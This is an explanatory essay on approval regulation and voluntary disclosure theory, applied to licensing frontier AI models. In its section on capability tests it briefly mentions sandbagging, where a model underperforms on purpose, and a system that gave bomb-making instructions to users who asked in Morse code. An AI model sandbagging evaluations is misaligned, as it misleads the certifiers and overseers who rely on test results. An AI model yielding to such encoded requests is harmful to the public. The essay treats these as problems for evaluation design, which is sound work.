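# How certifiers combine applicants' disclosures with costly tests, and what this means for licensing frontier AI

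## The approval decision and the information behind it

Under approval regulation, a firm must test a product and obtain a regulator's consent before selling or using it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, place two linked powers at its core: the regulator can require tests, and it can veto later steps, such as public release, based on the results. The best-known example is the licensing of new medicines by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Carpenter and Ting (2004), in *A Theory of Approval Regulation*, point to many others, including medical devices, genetically modified foods, broadcast frequencies and wetlands permits.

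In all of these, the party seeking approval (the applicant) knows more about the product than the body that grants approval (the certifier). The certifier may be a regulator, an agency or an accredited private assessor. *Testing, Disclosure and Approval* (Bizzotto, Vigier and Rudiger, 2020) starts from the observation that certifiers often rely both on information that applicants volunteer and on information that certifiers gather themselves, by testing or otherwise. For frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their day), the applicant would be the company that develops the model, and the product would be the model itself.

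### Who moves, and when

Every product has a type, which is what the product is really like. In the simplest case, the type is either safe or dangerous, and the certifier cannot see which.

1. The applicant learns something about the type, for instance from early trials or from internal tests of a model.
2. It discloses some or all of what it has, or it stays silent.
3. The certifier reads the file and either pays for a test of its own or does without.
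4. The certifier approves or rejects.

The applicant does not have to know the whole truth at step 1. In Carpenter and Ting's model, the firm is also unsure how good its product is, but it starts with a better guess than the regulator. This fits AI, where even developers have trouble predicting what a model will be able to do (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

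Other theorists arrange the steps differently, which affects the result. In Lichtig and Mass's *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games* (2024), the certifier chooses its test first, and the applicant takes that choice into account when deciding whether to disclose. In Carpenter and Ting's model, the applicant pays for the experiments and both sides see every result, so the applicant's only private information is what it knew before the experiments began. This is fairly close to how medicines are licensed, but further from the situation in frontier AI. Carpenter and Ezell sketch cases in which a regulator sees a laboratory but only some of its tests, or examines an original model but never sees the modified one.

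### What an application can prove

Hard evidence is evidence that the applicant can withhold but cannot fake, such as a laboratory record whose authenticity the certifier can check. Nobody can check a company's assurance that it takes safety seriously. An applicant with a dangerous product can give the same assurance just as easily, so it should hardly influence the certifier.

Hard evidence can still mislead when a firm chooses which results to submit. If a firm runs ten trials and submits only the three that went well, everything in its file may be true, but the certifier can allow for this selective disclosure only if it knows about the other seven. US drug law helps the certifier learn about trials by requiring firms to register a drug with the FDA before studying it in people. Carpenter and Ezell found that documentation for AI models is inconsistent and incomplete, and they warn that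 developers may never record some of their internal testing.

An applicant is silent when it applies without the evidence a good applicant might have supplied. How much a certifier can infer from this silence depends on unraveling, the chain of reasoning by which every type of applicant except the worst discloses its evidence.

### Belief and the approval bar

The certifier's belief is the probability it assigns to the product being safe, given the evidence so far. For example, a certifier with a belief of 0.7 expects 70 out of 100 similar products to be safe and 30 to be dangerous. In this example, the certifier has a test that flags 60% of dangerous products (the detection rate) and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

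| | Passes the test | Fails the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Dangerous | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Of the 75 products that pass, 63 are safe, so after a pass the belief rises to 63/75, or 0.84. After a fail it drops to 7/25, or 0.28. Bayes' rule is this calculation in general form:

belief after a pass = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.84

The numerator is the chance that a product is safe and passes, and the denominator is the chance that a product passes, safe or not. The test makes two kinds of error, the 12 misses and the 7 false alarms.

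Whether a belief of 0.84 is high enough for approval depends on the stakes. Suppose that approving a safe product gains 1, approving a dangerous one loses 4, and rejecting gives 0. If the certifier believes the product is safe with probability *q*, approval is worth *q* × 1 − (1 − *q*) × 4 on average, or 5*q* − 4. This is at least zero when *q* is 0.8 or more, so 0.8 is the approval bar, the lowest belief at which approving is at least as good as rejecting. If a safe approval brings a gain *G* and a dangerous one a loss *L*, the bar is *L* / (*G* + *L*). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 99, it rises to 0.99.

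At a belief of 0.7, the certifier would reject without testing. A pass raises that belief above the approval threshold, so the test can change the decision, which is the only reason to pay for it. Of every 100 applications, 75 pass, and approving only those yields 63 − 48 = 15. Rejecting all 100 yields 0, and approving all 100 loses 50. The test is therefore worth up to 0.15 per application.

The applicant's own bar for release is usually lower than the regulator's. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a firm that earns the same from a product whether or not the product harms other people. Left alone, such a firm releases the product at once and never withdraws it. Real firms worry about their reputations and lawsuits, so the model overstates the conflict, but there is usually still a gap. Because of this gap, approval regulation affects firms even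 before a decision is made, partly by making them test more than they otherwise would to meet the regulator's higher bar.

Both sides can reason about the approval decision in advance, so the theory also needs the concept of commitment, which is the certifier's ability to bind itself to a rule it would later be tempted to drop. Suppose an agency has announced that it tests every application, and one applicant's file raises its belief that the applicant qualifies to 0.97. The test would cost money and probably wouldn't change the decision, but an agency with commitment runs it anyway. Bizzotto and colleagues show that when a certifier cannot commit to how much information it will gather, applicants may disclose less.

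An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing their own strategy and the beliefs are consistent with the strategies. Suppose all safe applicants submit a record that dangerous ones cannot produce, and the certifier rejects any application without it. This is an equilibrium because safe applicants would lose by withholding the record, dangerous ones have none to submit, and the certifier is right to treat a missing record as a sign of danger. Equilibria seldom separate safe and dangerous applicants this completely. In the one that Carpenter and Ting derive, firms with the best private information and early results tend to apply soonest, while the others run more experiments or give up. The risk of refusal deters firms with the worst products, but it cannot screen out products just below the standard.

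### A test that can only prove danger

The test in the table errs in both directions, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models err almost only by missing capabilities that a model has. If a model carries out a certain cyberattack in a controlled setting, it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the prompts, tools or extra training that would have brought it out. Trying to bring out everything a model can do is called elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound.

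Barnett and Thiergart's main example is from 2024. CyberSecEval 2 is a set of tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of its buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and a working routine. The rate rose to 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several. A certifier that had relied on the 5% figure would have badly underestimated the model. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, and Barnett and Thiergart think elicitation may become easier as developers train models for such work from the start, though they call this very uncertain.

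Whether a clean test result is enough for approval depends on the test's detection rate. Assume the same initial belief of 0.7 and a test that never raises a false alarm. If the test detects 60% of dangerous models, a clean result raises the belief to 0.85 and the certifier approves. If weak elicitation cuts the detection rate to 30%, a clean result raises the belief only to 0.77, which is below the bar. The break-even detection rate is about 42%, or about 98% if the bar is 0.99.

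Nobody knows how to infer the detection rate from a test report. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says testers should try as hard as a motivated bad actor would, but acknowledges that there is always another way to improve the model's score, so how much elicitation is enough remains an open question. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. One system gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, and this was discovered only after its release. A reported failure to elicit a dangerous capability therefore means little unless the testers also say how hard they tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim without that information as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

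A clean result is still useful, since even the weak test raised the belief from 0.70 to 0.77, and gaps in testing are not evidence that a hidden capability exists. Where the worry is misuse by people, the certifier needs to know only what likely attackers could get out of the model, not its full potential. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle stay ahead of attackers, but they do not think current testing achieves this. It is harder to certify a model that might act on abilities its testers never found, or one that underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

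Certifiers also need to interpret positive test results with care. Bengio and colleagues note that models sometimes reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates the score. Even a real capability does not establish that a system is dangerous. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), drawing on the philosophical literature, defines a capability as something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". The danger also depends on whether the system is inclined to use the capability and on the conditions in which it operates. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a model examined under restricted access may carry different risks once somebody connects it to stronger tools or offers it to other users. The system in use can therefore differ from the one the certifier approved.

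### Approval beside other forms of control

When a product needs approval, someone other than the firm decides whether it can be released, based on evidence the firm had to produce. If a government only requires tests, audits or published reports, the firm still makes that decision.

Under liability, the firm releases when it likes and pays if a court finds it responsible for harm. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between liability and safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. These considerations conflict for frontier AI. The developer knows more about the risk, which favours liability. But no company could pay for a true catastrophe, and harm can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, which favours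 setting rules in advance. Shavell's earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows that neither instrument alone reduces risk to the right level, because the regulator lacks knowledge and the firm may escape paying.

With voluntary labels, the seller pays for a certificate, and buyers interpret it and decide whether to buy. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler (2024) find that a profit-seeking certifier prefers an arrangement in which only some sellers learn the quality of their goods, so buyers get only partial disclosure.

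Monitoring after release can use better information than the approval decision, since some harms appear only in use. Henry and colleagues describe the whole sequence with three thresholds for the planner's belief that the product is safe. The planner abandons the project if the belief falls below the first, releases the product if it rises above the second, and withdraws the product if it later falls to the third. The possibility of withdrawal lowers the approval bar. If a recall could avert half the loss in the example above, approving a dangerous product would cause a loss of 2 instead of 4, and the bar would fall from 0.8 to about 0.67. The size of this effect depends on whether the release can be undone, and *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) focuses on activities that are costly to reverse. Bengio and colleagues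 judge that problems with AI models are difficult to fix after release and that the measures now available have limited effect, so the bar for these models stays closer to 0.8.

Most industries mix these instruments. Medicines go through trials before approval and some surveillance after it, and their makers also face the threat of lawsuits.

### Why frontier AI raises the question now

Developers already make consequential release decisions based partly on capability tests, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before release. The developer knows what went into the training data, which safety problems arose and how the model did on internal tests, and it often has stronger systems in-house than any the public can use. Outsiders who want to check a developer's judgement lack other things besides access to the model.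 *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of asymmetry, including expertise and computing power. Governments have begun to act as certifiers without publishing the standard a model must meet. A 2026 commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank hostile to licensing, describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable returned to the public after weeks offline over safety concerns, and how OpenAI delayed a model at the reported request of the White House. The commentary objects that no one knows what made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

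## What applicants reveal when disclosure is voluntary

An applicant with good evidence has an obvious reason to show it. The theory of voluntary disclosure starts from the result that, under certain conditions, even applicants with poor products reveal what they know, though no law requires it. This result is called unraveling, and most of the later theory shows how it fails when one of the conditions does not hold.

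### The unraveling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with a seller of boxed apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many. The seller can label the box with the exact number, make a vaguer claim such as "at least three", or say nothing. The seller cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards at no cost.

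Suppose buyers at first take an unlabelled box to be an average one, with 50 apples.

1. Sellers with more than 50 apples get a better price by stating the number, so only boxes with 50 or fewer stay unlabelled.
2. Buyers work this out and expect an unlabelled box to hold about 25.
3. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples now do better by stating the number, and the average unlabelled box falls to about 12.
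4. The process continues until only empty boxes have no label, and nobody pays anything for them.

Vague claims unravel in the same way. If a seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers assume the worst quality that fits the disclosure, so the seller gains nothing by holding back. Grossman chose a monopolist that never sells to the same customers again because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading them.

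Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion in *Good News and Bad News* for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party selects data to influence a decision. One of his examples is a firm facing its regulator. If communication is free and the regulator can detect any withholding, the regulator assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the firm does best to disclose everything.

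In a licensing decision, the process can stop earlier. If the approval bar is 0.8, applicants only need to show that they clear it. Those that can will, and the certifier rejects the rest without learning how far below the bar each one falls. It still makes the same decisions it would make with full information.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The applicant knows its product's type, and the certifier knows that it knows.
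- Every type has hard evidence that sets it apart from worse types.
- Disclosure costs nothing, in money or in secrets given away.
- The certifier can check the evidence for free.
- The certifier knows that the applicant wants approval, and it reads silence sceptically.

The experiments covered later test whether real people are this sceptical. Grossman stressed that there are limits to what a seller can prove, and he proposed warranties for qualities that are too costly to verify. For example, a car's build quality is hard to describe, but anyone can see whether the car breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdown. Buyers then treat anything less than a full warranty as a bad sign.

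### Applicants who may have no evidence

Dye (1985) dropped the assumption that every applicant has evidence, and Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this case further. Some firms have never run the trial, or ran it and got no usable result. They cannot prove that they lack evidence, so a firm with bad results can pretend to have none.

To see how far this protects the bad firms, let a product's quality be a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Quality can stand for the probability that the product is safe, judged from the applicant's evidence. Evidence exists with probability *q*, whatever the quality, and each applicant wants the certifier's belief about its quality to be as high as possible. The certifier's belief about a silent applicant is the average quality of all the silent ones.

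Take 1,000 applicants and *q* = 0.5. The 500 applicants without evidence have an average quality of 0.5. Among the other 500, those above some cutoff *t* disclose and those below it hide. An applicant exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent, so *t* must equal the belief that follows silence. The silent group contains the 500 without evidence and 500*t* who are hiding, with an average quality of *t*/2:

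*t* = (500 × 0.5 + 500*t* × *t*/2) / (500 + 500*t*)

The solution is 0.414. For any *q*, the cutoff is √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)). This formula follows from Jung and Kwon's equilibrium condition, as restated in *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026).

| Probability of evidence | Cutoff | Disclose | Hide bad evidence | Have no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 293 | 207 | 500 |
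| 0.9 | 0.240 | 684 | 216 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 900 | 90 | 10 |

As evidence becomes more common, fewer applicants stay silent, but a larger share of those who do are hiding something. That share is 29% at *q* = 0.5, 68% at 0.9 and 90% at 0.99. Silence is therefore a much worse sign in an industry where almost everybody tests. Even there, unraveling is never complete, because a few silent firms really have no evidence and others can hide among them.

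These applicants benefit from every small rise in the certifier's belief, but an applicant for a licence cares only whether that belief reaches the bar. This changes the outcome sharply. If *q* is still 0.5 and the bar is 0.4, the average quality of the silent group cannot fall below 0.414, however the applicants with evidence behave. The certifier therefore approves applicants who disclose nothing. All 1,000 products are approved, including 200 whose makers hold evidence that the quality is below 0.4.

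If the bar rises to 0.5 and applicants show any evidence that clears it, the silent group consists of the 500 without evidence and the 250 whose evidence shows a quality below 0.5. Their average quality is 0.417, so the certifier rejects them all. Approvals drop from 1,000 to 250. About 250 of the rejected products are good enough but have no evidence to prove it.

With a bar of 0.8 or 0.99, applicants who disclose nothing fail at every value of *q*, because the silent group's average never exceeds 0.5. A high bar therefore prevents applicants from passing by hiding bad evidence, but it also means the certifier refuses good products whose makers have no evidence to disclose.

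### Disclosure that costs something

Disclosing evidence can also be costly, since the applicant may have to pay for an audit or reveal a trade secret to competitors. In Verrecchia (1983), disclosure has a fixed cost *c*, and only applicants with quality above a cutoff *t* disclose. An applicant at the cutoff is indifferent between disclosing, which yields *t* − *c*, and staying silent, which yields the average quality below *t*. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is *t*/2, so the cutoff is 2*c*. With a cost of 0.1, applicants below 0.2 stay silent even though the certifier knows they all have evidence. If the cost is more than 0.5, nobody discloses.

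Bertomeu and colleagues show that a disclosure cost need not leave any applicants silent, although accounting researchers often say that it must. When quality is spread evenly, applicants just above the bottom gain little by setting themselves apart from those below, so a small cost stops them from disclosing. This can change if very bad cases are common enough. In one of the paper's examples, the applicants below any cutoff in the lower half are on average one unit worse than the cutoff. An applicant at the cutoff gains one unit by disclosing, wherever the cutoff lies, so any cost below one unit leaves no stable group of silent applicants. By this logic, silence should be rarest in fields where the worst products are far worse than the merely poor ones.

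Their main contribution is to treat the models above as cases of one theory. Each applicant has a private cost of disclosure, which the certifier cannot see. If the cost is the same for everybody, the result is Verrecchia's model. If it is zero with probability *q* and infinite otherwise, the result is Dye's, since having no evidence is like facing an infinite cost of showing it. In every version, the belief *P* after silence solves one equation:

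*P* = the average quality of applicants whose quality is below *P* + *c*

This equation can have several solutions. In one of Bertomeu and colleagues' numerical examples, with a fixed cost of 3, three values of silence (about 2.9, 3.7 and 5.8) are each consistent with rational behaviour on both sides. The same applicants under the same rules could therefore be judged harshly or leniently for staying silent, depending on what everybody expects. Bertomeu and colleagues argue for the most lenient of the three, because applicants who prefer it could credibly propose it.

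They also compared the theory with data on 19,060 yearly observations of firms whose managers could choose to forecast the next year's earnings. With a fixed cost or missing evidence alone, no firm should disclose news below the cutoff, yet many firms in the sample did. Good news made disclosure only slightly more likely. Their estimates imply that a firm whose earnings matched analysts' expectations issued a forecast about 34% of the time, compared with about 38% for a firm one standard deviation better.

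Disclosure costs that vary from firm to firm can explain this pattern, but the estimated variation is so large that it implies a negative cost for about a third of firms, meaning that disclosure benefits them apart from the news itself. "Cost" in this model covers everything that pushes a manager towards or away from disclosing, so the estimate measures how much firms differ without explaining why. The estimate also depends on the assumption that costs are unrelated to the news. If they are related, several different estimates fit the same data.

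### Applicants with many results

An applicant with one test result can show it or hide it, but an applicant with several can also choose which to show. The simplest way to do this is best-of-*n* reporting, in which the applicant runs a test *n* times and reports the highest score. Suppose scores are pure luck, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that all *n* scores fall below *x* is *xⁿ*, so the highest score averages *n*/(*n* + 1). The average is 0.5 with one run, 0.8 with four and 0.9 with nine, though the product is the same throughout.

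A certifier that knows *n* can correct for this. If it knows an applicant ran the test nine times, a best score of 0.9 is slightly disappointing, since 61% of applicants with nine runs would do better by luck alone. If it believes the applicant ran the test only once, the same score puts them in the top tenth. A certifier that knows only how often applicants in general repeat their tests can be right on average, but it overrates those with many runs and underrates those with few. Anyone who can test in private can report only their best score, including a developer that picks which version of a model to enter on a public leaderboard.

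An applicant with a large dataset can do more than submit its best result. Gao (2023) observes in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* that it is easier to verify that submitted data are real than that they are complete. In this model, the applicant knows whether its product is good, but the certifier doesn't know how much data the applicant has. The applicant can delete any observations it likes, and it does so to make the rest look like the complete dataset of a better product.

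For example, a good product might pass 80% of trials and a bad one 40%. The maker of a bad product runs 100 trials and gets 40 passes and 60 failures. It can delete 50 of the failures and submit 40 passes and 10 failures, the same record an honest firm with a good product would have after 50 trials. The certifier cannot tell the two apart, so it trusts both less than the honest firm deserves. If the honest firm runs 100 trials, its record is harder to imitate, because it has 80 passes and a bad product would need 200 trials to get that many.

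Selective deletion thus helps firms with bad products and a lot of data, and hurts firms with good products and little data. In earlier models by Shin, where each item is plainly good or bad news, applicants drop all the bad news. In Gao's model, they keep some failures because a file without any would look unnatural. This whole effect occurs because the certifier is unsure how large the original dataset was. If the certifier knows the size, unraveling is complete again. A register of trials is therefore valuable even if it contains no results.

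### Applicants who choose the test

So far we have assumed that an applicant either has evidence or doesn't. In practice, an applicant also decides which test to take, often without telling anybody. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies an applicant that starts out knowing no more than the market. It secretly picks a test, which may not give a usable result, and then decides whether to show the outcome. If it shows nothing, the market cannot tell which test it took, or whether the result was bad or unusable.

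In the uniform example, two free tests reveal an applicant's exact quality when they work, but test A works half the time and test B works nine times in ten. If the market expects applicants to take A, it values those who disclose nothing at 0.414. An applicant who secretly takes B, and shows only results above 0.414, then gets an average valuation of 0.57 instead of the 0.5 that A would bring. The market cannot go on expecting A, because applicants would switch. If it expects B, it values those who disclose nothing at 0.240, and applicants take B because switching to A would bring an average of only 0.38 instead of 0.5.

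DeMarzo and colleagues call the general rule the minimum principle. In equilibrium, the applicant chooses the test and disclosure policy that make the value of silence as low as possible. Unraveling is the special case in which silence has the lowest possible value. The principle partly helps a certifier, because it favours reliable and accurate tests, but it depends on the applicant's choice of test being secret. If everybody could see which test the applicant took, the applicant would get 0.5 on average with any test, and would prefer not to test if testing cost anything.

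The principle also favours tests that are too easy. Applicants want to stand apart from the silent group, and finer grades among good results don't help them do that. A simple pass/fail test is enough, with a pass mark equal to the value of silence. In the example with test B, the pass mark would be 0.24, and the market would learn only that products that pass average 0.62. A planner who wanted valuations to track true quality would set the mark halfway between the value of a pass and the value of silence, which is about 0.54 in this example. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a minimum standard for tests would improve information. If tests are costly, it could also save money, because fewer applicants would take one.

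This carries over to licensing only with some care, because the basic model assumes that applicants gain in proportion to the market's valuation. An applicant facing a bar of 0.8 gains nothing from a pass that lifts the belief to 0.62. It would choose a harder test, but only the easiest one that still convinces the certifier. In this example, that test has a pass mark of 0.6, since products above 0.6 average 0.8. The certifier would then approve many products between 0.6 and 0.8 that it would refuse if it knew their exact quality.

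Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, add that better evidence usually costs more to gather. In their model, an applicant chooses how much to learn about its product, pays more for finer information, and then decides whether to pay a third party to certify the result. The applicant buys only enough evidence to tell whether the product is good, in which case it pays for certification, or bad, in which case it stays silent. This remains true as the cost of evidence falls towards zero, so the outcome when evidence is nearly free is worse than the outcome that's possible when it is free.

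Surprisingly, a small certification fee can leave the reader of the evidence better informed. If certification is free, the applicant will certify any result even slightly better than what the reader assumes about silence. No stable interpretation of silence is then compatible with the applicant learning anything, so it learns nothing and certifies that it has learned nothing. A modest fee makes some results not worth certifying, so silence can have a consistent meaning and gathering evidence can be worthwhile.

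They also find that the reader never does better by watching the applicant gather evidence. If the reader can watch, the applicant can openly choose to learn nothing, and the reader then has no reason to think worse of it for staying silent. If the reader can't watch, the applicant is tempted to investigate in secret, and the reader benefits from what the applicant finds.

This seems to conflict with the lesson from best-of-*n* reporting, where the certifier needs to know about every run. For licensing, the conflict is probably smaller than it looks. The applicant in Whitmeyer and Zhang's model can learn nothing and still keep the average valuation. But if the initial belief is below the approval bar, the certifier will refuse an applicant that visibly learns nothing, so the applicant has a reason to test even under observation. If the initial belief is above the bar, openness could discourage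 testing, and the certifier would have to require tests instead of waiting for them.

### Certifiers that live on fees

Some applicants stay silent because the test is too expensive for them. In a numerical example by DeMarzo and colleagues, where costs vary between applicants, 47% take the test and silent applicants are valued at 0.44, slightly below the initial 0.5. If a single profit-seeking certifier sells the test, its fee lowers the share of applicants who take it to 30%.

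Asseyer and Weksler explain why such a certifier may want some sellers to remain uncertified. Their argument requires that certification cost the certifier something, however little, and that a better good be worth more to a seller who keeps it.

Suppose half of all goods are worth 100 to buyers and half are worth 20. Keeping a high-value good is worth 80 to the seller, and keeping a low-value one is worth nothing. Sellers do not know which kind they have. If every seller buys a certificate, buyers assume that any uncertified good is low-value and offer 20 for it. A seller without a certificate would therefore keep the good, which is worth 40 to the seller on average. Certified sellers earn 60 on average, so the certifier can charge the difference, 20.

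If only two thirds of sellers buy an examination, buyers will pay 40 for an uncertified good, because many uncertified sellers never had theirs examined. A seller who pays for the examination can sell for 100 if the result is good, or hide it and sell for 40 if it is bad. That averages 70, so the certifier can charge 30. It takes in the same revenue as before from a third fewer examinations, so it earns more profit if each examination costs anything to carry out. The certifier is in effect selling the right to hide bad results, which has value only if some uncertified sellers were never examined. The certifier's pricing therefore creates the group of applicants without evidence that Dye took as given.

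A regulator who wants buyers to know as much as possible would choose a less precise certificate. If the lowest grade includes both bad and middling goods, goods with that grade still sell for enough that the certifier prefers to sell certificates to every seller, and unraveling then leads sellers to disclose their grades. Asseyer and Weksler point to the US Energy Star label, which has very few grades and covers 96% of the dishwasher market. Credit ratings have around 20 grades, and only about half of US municipal bonds carry one. These cases fit the theory, but the two markets differ in many other ways. The mechanism also requires that uncertified goods can be sold, which a licensing requirement would prevent, so it applies to AI mainly where assessment by private firms stays voluntary.

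### When the good type has nothing to show

Unraveling starts when the best type proves what it is. The next best follows, and silence becomes a bad sign. This is plausible for most products. The maker of a strong aircraft part, for example, can load it past its rated limit in front of a witness, while the maker of a weak one cannot. When the concern is dangerous capabilities in AI models, the best type is a model that lacks them. But as the previous section explained, a test can prove that a model has a capability, not that it lacks one. The best applicants may therefore have no hard evidence that their models lack dangerous capabilities, in which case unraveling would not start. This is an inference from the theory, since none of the disclosure models above was built for this case.

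The framework of Bertomeu and colleagues lets the chance of having evidence depend on quality, so it can cover the case where only dangerous models produce evidence. Suppose 70 of 100 models are safe because they lack a dangerous capability, but their developers have no evidence that proves it. The developers of the 30 dangerous models may have a record of a successful attack, but they have no reason to volunteer it. None of the developers disclose anything, so the certifier still believes that each model has a 0.7 chance of being safe. If it requires a chance of at least 0.8, it refuses every model, including the 70 safe ones. If it requires only 0.6, it approves every model, including the 30 dangerous ones. In Dye's model, by contrast, silence lowers the certifier's belief because some good applicants can disclose evidence that sets them apart.

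A developer that has tested hard and found nothing can still show records of the tools, staff time and extra training it used. Some unraveling could then occur over effort, with the most thorough developers showing their records and the certifier assuming that the others did little. But a developer that wants a low score can also select its results. If nine attempts at elicitation give scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the lowest averages 0.1 and the highest 0.9, and the highest is the better measure of what the model can do. A developer that reports only the weakest attempt submits a genuine record that badly understates the risk. As with best-of-*n* reporting, the certifier has to know about every attempt.

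Grossman's warranty is another possible way round the problem. A developer that cannot prove its model harmless could promise to pay for any harm, and one that knew its model was dangerous would be reluctant to do the same. This might work for moderate harms that a court could trace to the model. It fails for catastrophes because no developer could keep the promise, so making it costs a developer with a dangerous model no more than one with a safe model.

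The difficulty is specific to proving that a model lacks a capability. Developers can produce hard evidence of other favourable facts, such as how they protect a model against theft or which safeguards they have installed, and an assessor can inspect these directly. If a developer stays silent on such points, a certifier has better grounds for inferring that the facts are unfavourable.

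## What changes when the certifier can run its own test

In the disclosure models above, the certifier can only interpret what applicants show or withhold. Real certifiers can also run their own tests. Bizzotto and colleagues show that this can make applicants less forthcoming, even though a test can expose what they hide. An applicant who knows that the certifier will test doubtful cases has less reason to settle the doubts itself.

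*Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021) describes a model by Bizzotto and colleagues that is close to its own. The product is one of two types, and the applicant provides its information first. The certifier then decides whether to pay a fixed fee for a test, which has two possible results and a fixed accuracy, before approving or rejecting the product. The certifier cannot commit beforehand to how much it will test.

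Both models are examples of Bayesian persuasion, in which the applicant chooses what evidence to produce before it knows the result, and everybody sees that result. A firm that announces a public trial in advance is in roughly this position. Unlike the applicants in the previous section, it cannot hide a bad result, but it can choose a trial whose possible results suit it.

### When a test is worth its cost

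The numbers from the first section can be extended to a test that costs money. Approving a safe product still gains 1 and approving a dangerous one loses 4, so the approval bar is 0.8. The test costs 0.15, detects 75% of dangerous products and never fails a safe one. If the certifier's belief is *b*, its options are worth:

- reject: 0
- approve without a test: *b* − 4(1 − *b*) = 5*b* − 4
- test, and approve after a pass: *b* − 4 × 0.25 × (1 − *b*) − 0.15 = 2*b* − 1.15

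Testing is the best option when *b* is between 0.575 and 0.95. Below that range, rejecting is better because too few products are safe to justify the cost of the test, and above it, approving untested is better because too few are dangerous.

Suppose the initial belief is 0.7 and applicants disclose nothing. The certifier tests everyone. Of 1,200 applicants, 840 have safe products and 360 have dangerous ones. The test catches 270 of the dangerous products and misses 90, so the certifier approves 930 applicants, or 77.5%. After paying for the tests, it earns 0.25 per applicant.

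### Evidence that takes the place of the test

If the applicant does not yet know whether its product is safe or dangerous and can run any public trial at no cost, its best choice is a demanding one, in which safe products succeed 45% of the time and dangerous ones 5.6% of the time.

| | Trial succeeds | Trial fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 380 | 460 | 840 |
| Dangerous | 20 | 340 | 360 |
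| Belief afterwards | 0.95 | 0.575 | 0.70 |
| Certifier's response | Approves untested | Tests | |

At these two beliefs the certifier is indifferent between its options, and the table assumes that it picks the one the applicant prefers. A slightly different trial would make the certifier strictly prefer that option and leave the applicant almost as well off.

An applicant is willing to choose a trial that most safe products fail, because a product that fails only goes on to the certifier's test, which safe products always pass. A product that passes the trial skips that test. Skipping it helps the applicant only if the product is dangerous, so the applicant wants a trial that sometimes lets a dangerous product through and never leads to outright rejection.

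The certifier now tests 800 applicants instead of 1,200. It catches 255 of the 340 dangerous products in that group and approves the other 85, along with 20 dangerous products it doesn't test. Dangerous approvals therefore rise from 90 to 105, or from 7.5% to 8.75% of applicants. Total approvals rise from 930 to 945, or 78.75% of applicants. The additional approvals are all dangerous products, because the certifier approves every safe product in both cases.

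The certifier is no worse off by its own accounting. It saves 60 units by running 400 fewer tests and loses 60 from the 15 extra dangerous approvals, so it still earns 0.25 per applicant. The two amounts cancel because the applicant raises the certifier's belief only to the point where the certifier is indifferent between testing and not testing. The public may still be worse off, because if a dangerous product does 8 units of harm and the certifier counts only 4, the extra approvals do 120 units of harm and the saving is still 60.

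This outcome depends on the certifier's inability to commit. If it could commit to rejecting, without a test, any application that left its belief that the product is safe below 0.95, the applicant would choose a trial that every safe product passes and that exposes 316 of the 360 dangerous ones, because no weaker trial would win approval. The certifier would run no tests and earn about 0.55 per applicant. Without commitment, applicants can ignore this threat, because a certifier that receives an uninformative application still believes the product is safe with probability 0.7 and does better to test than to reject. Bizzotto and colleagues find that a lack of commitment reduces disclosure in this sense.

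### Why a worse test can serve the certifier better

Bizzotto and colleagues also show that a certifier choosing between two tests may prefer to commit to the more expensive or less accurate one. The running example reproduces this result. In the table, only the cost of the test changes, and the applicant chooses the best trial for each cost.

| Cost of the test | Certifier tests between | Applicants tested | Dangerous products approved (% of applicants) | Certifier earns |
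|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.525 and 0.983 | 62% | 8.0% | 0.35 |
| 0.15 | 0.575 and 0.950 | 67% | 8.75% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 and 0.917 | 74% | 9.1% | 0.15 |
| 0.35 | 0.675 and 0.883 | 0% | 9.2% | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.750 and 0.833 | 0% | 14.0% | 0.14 |

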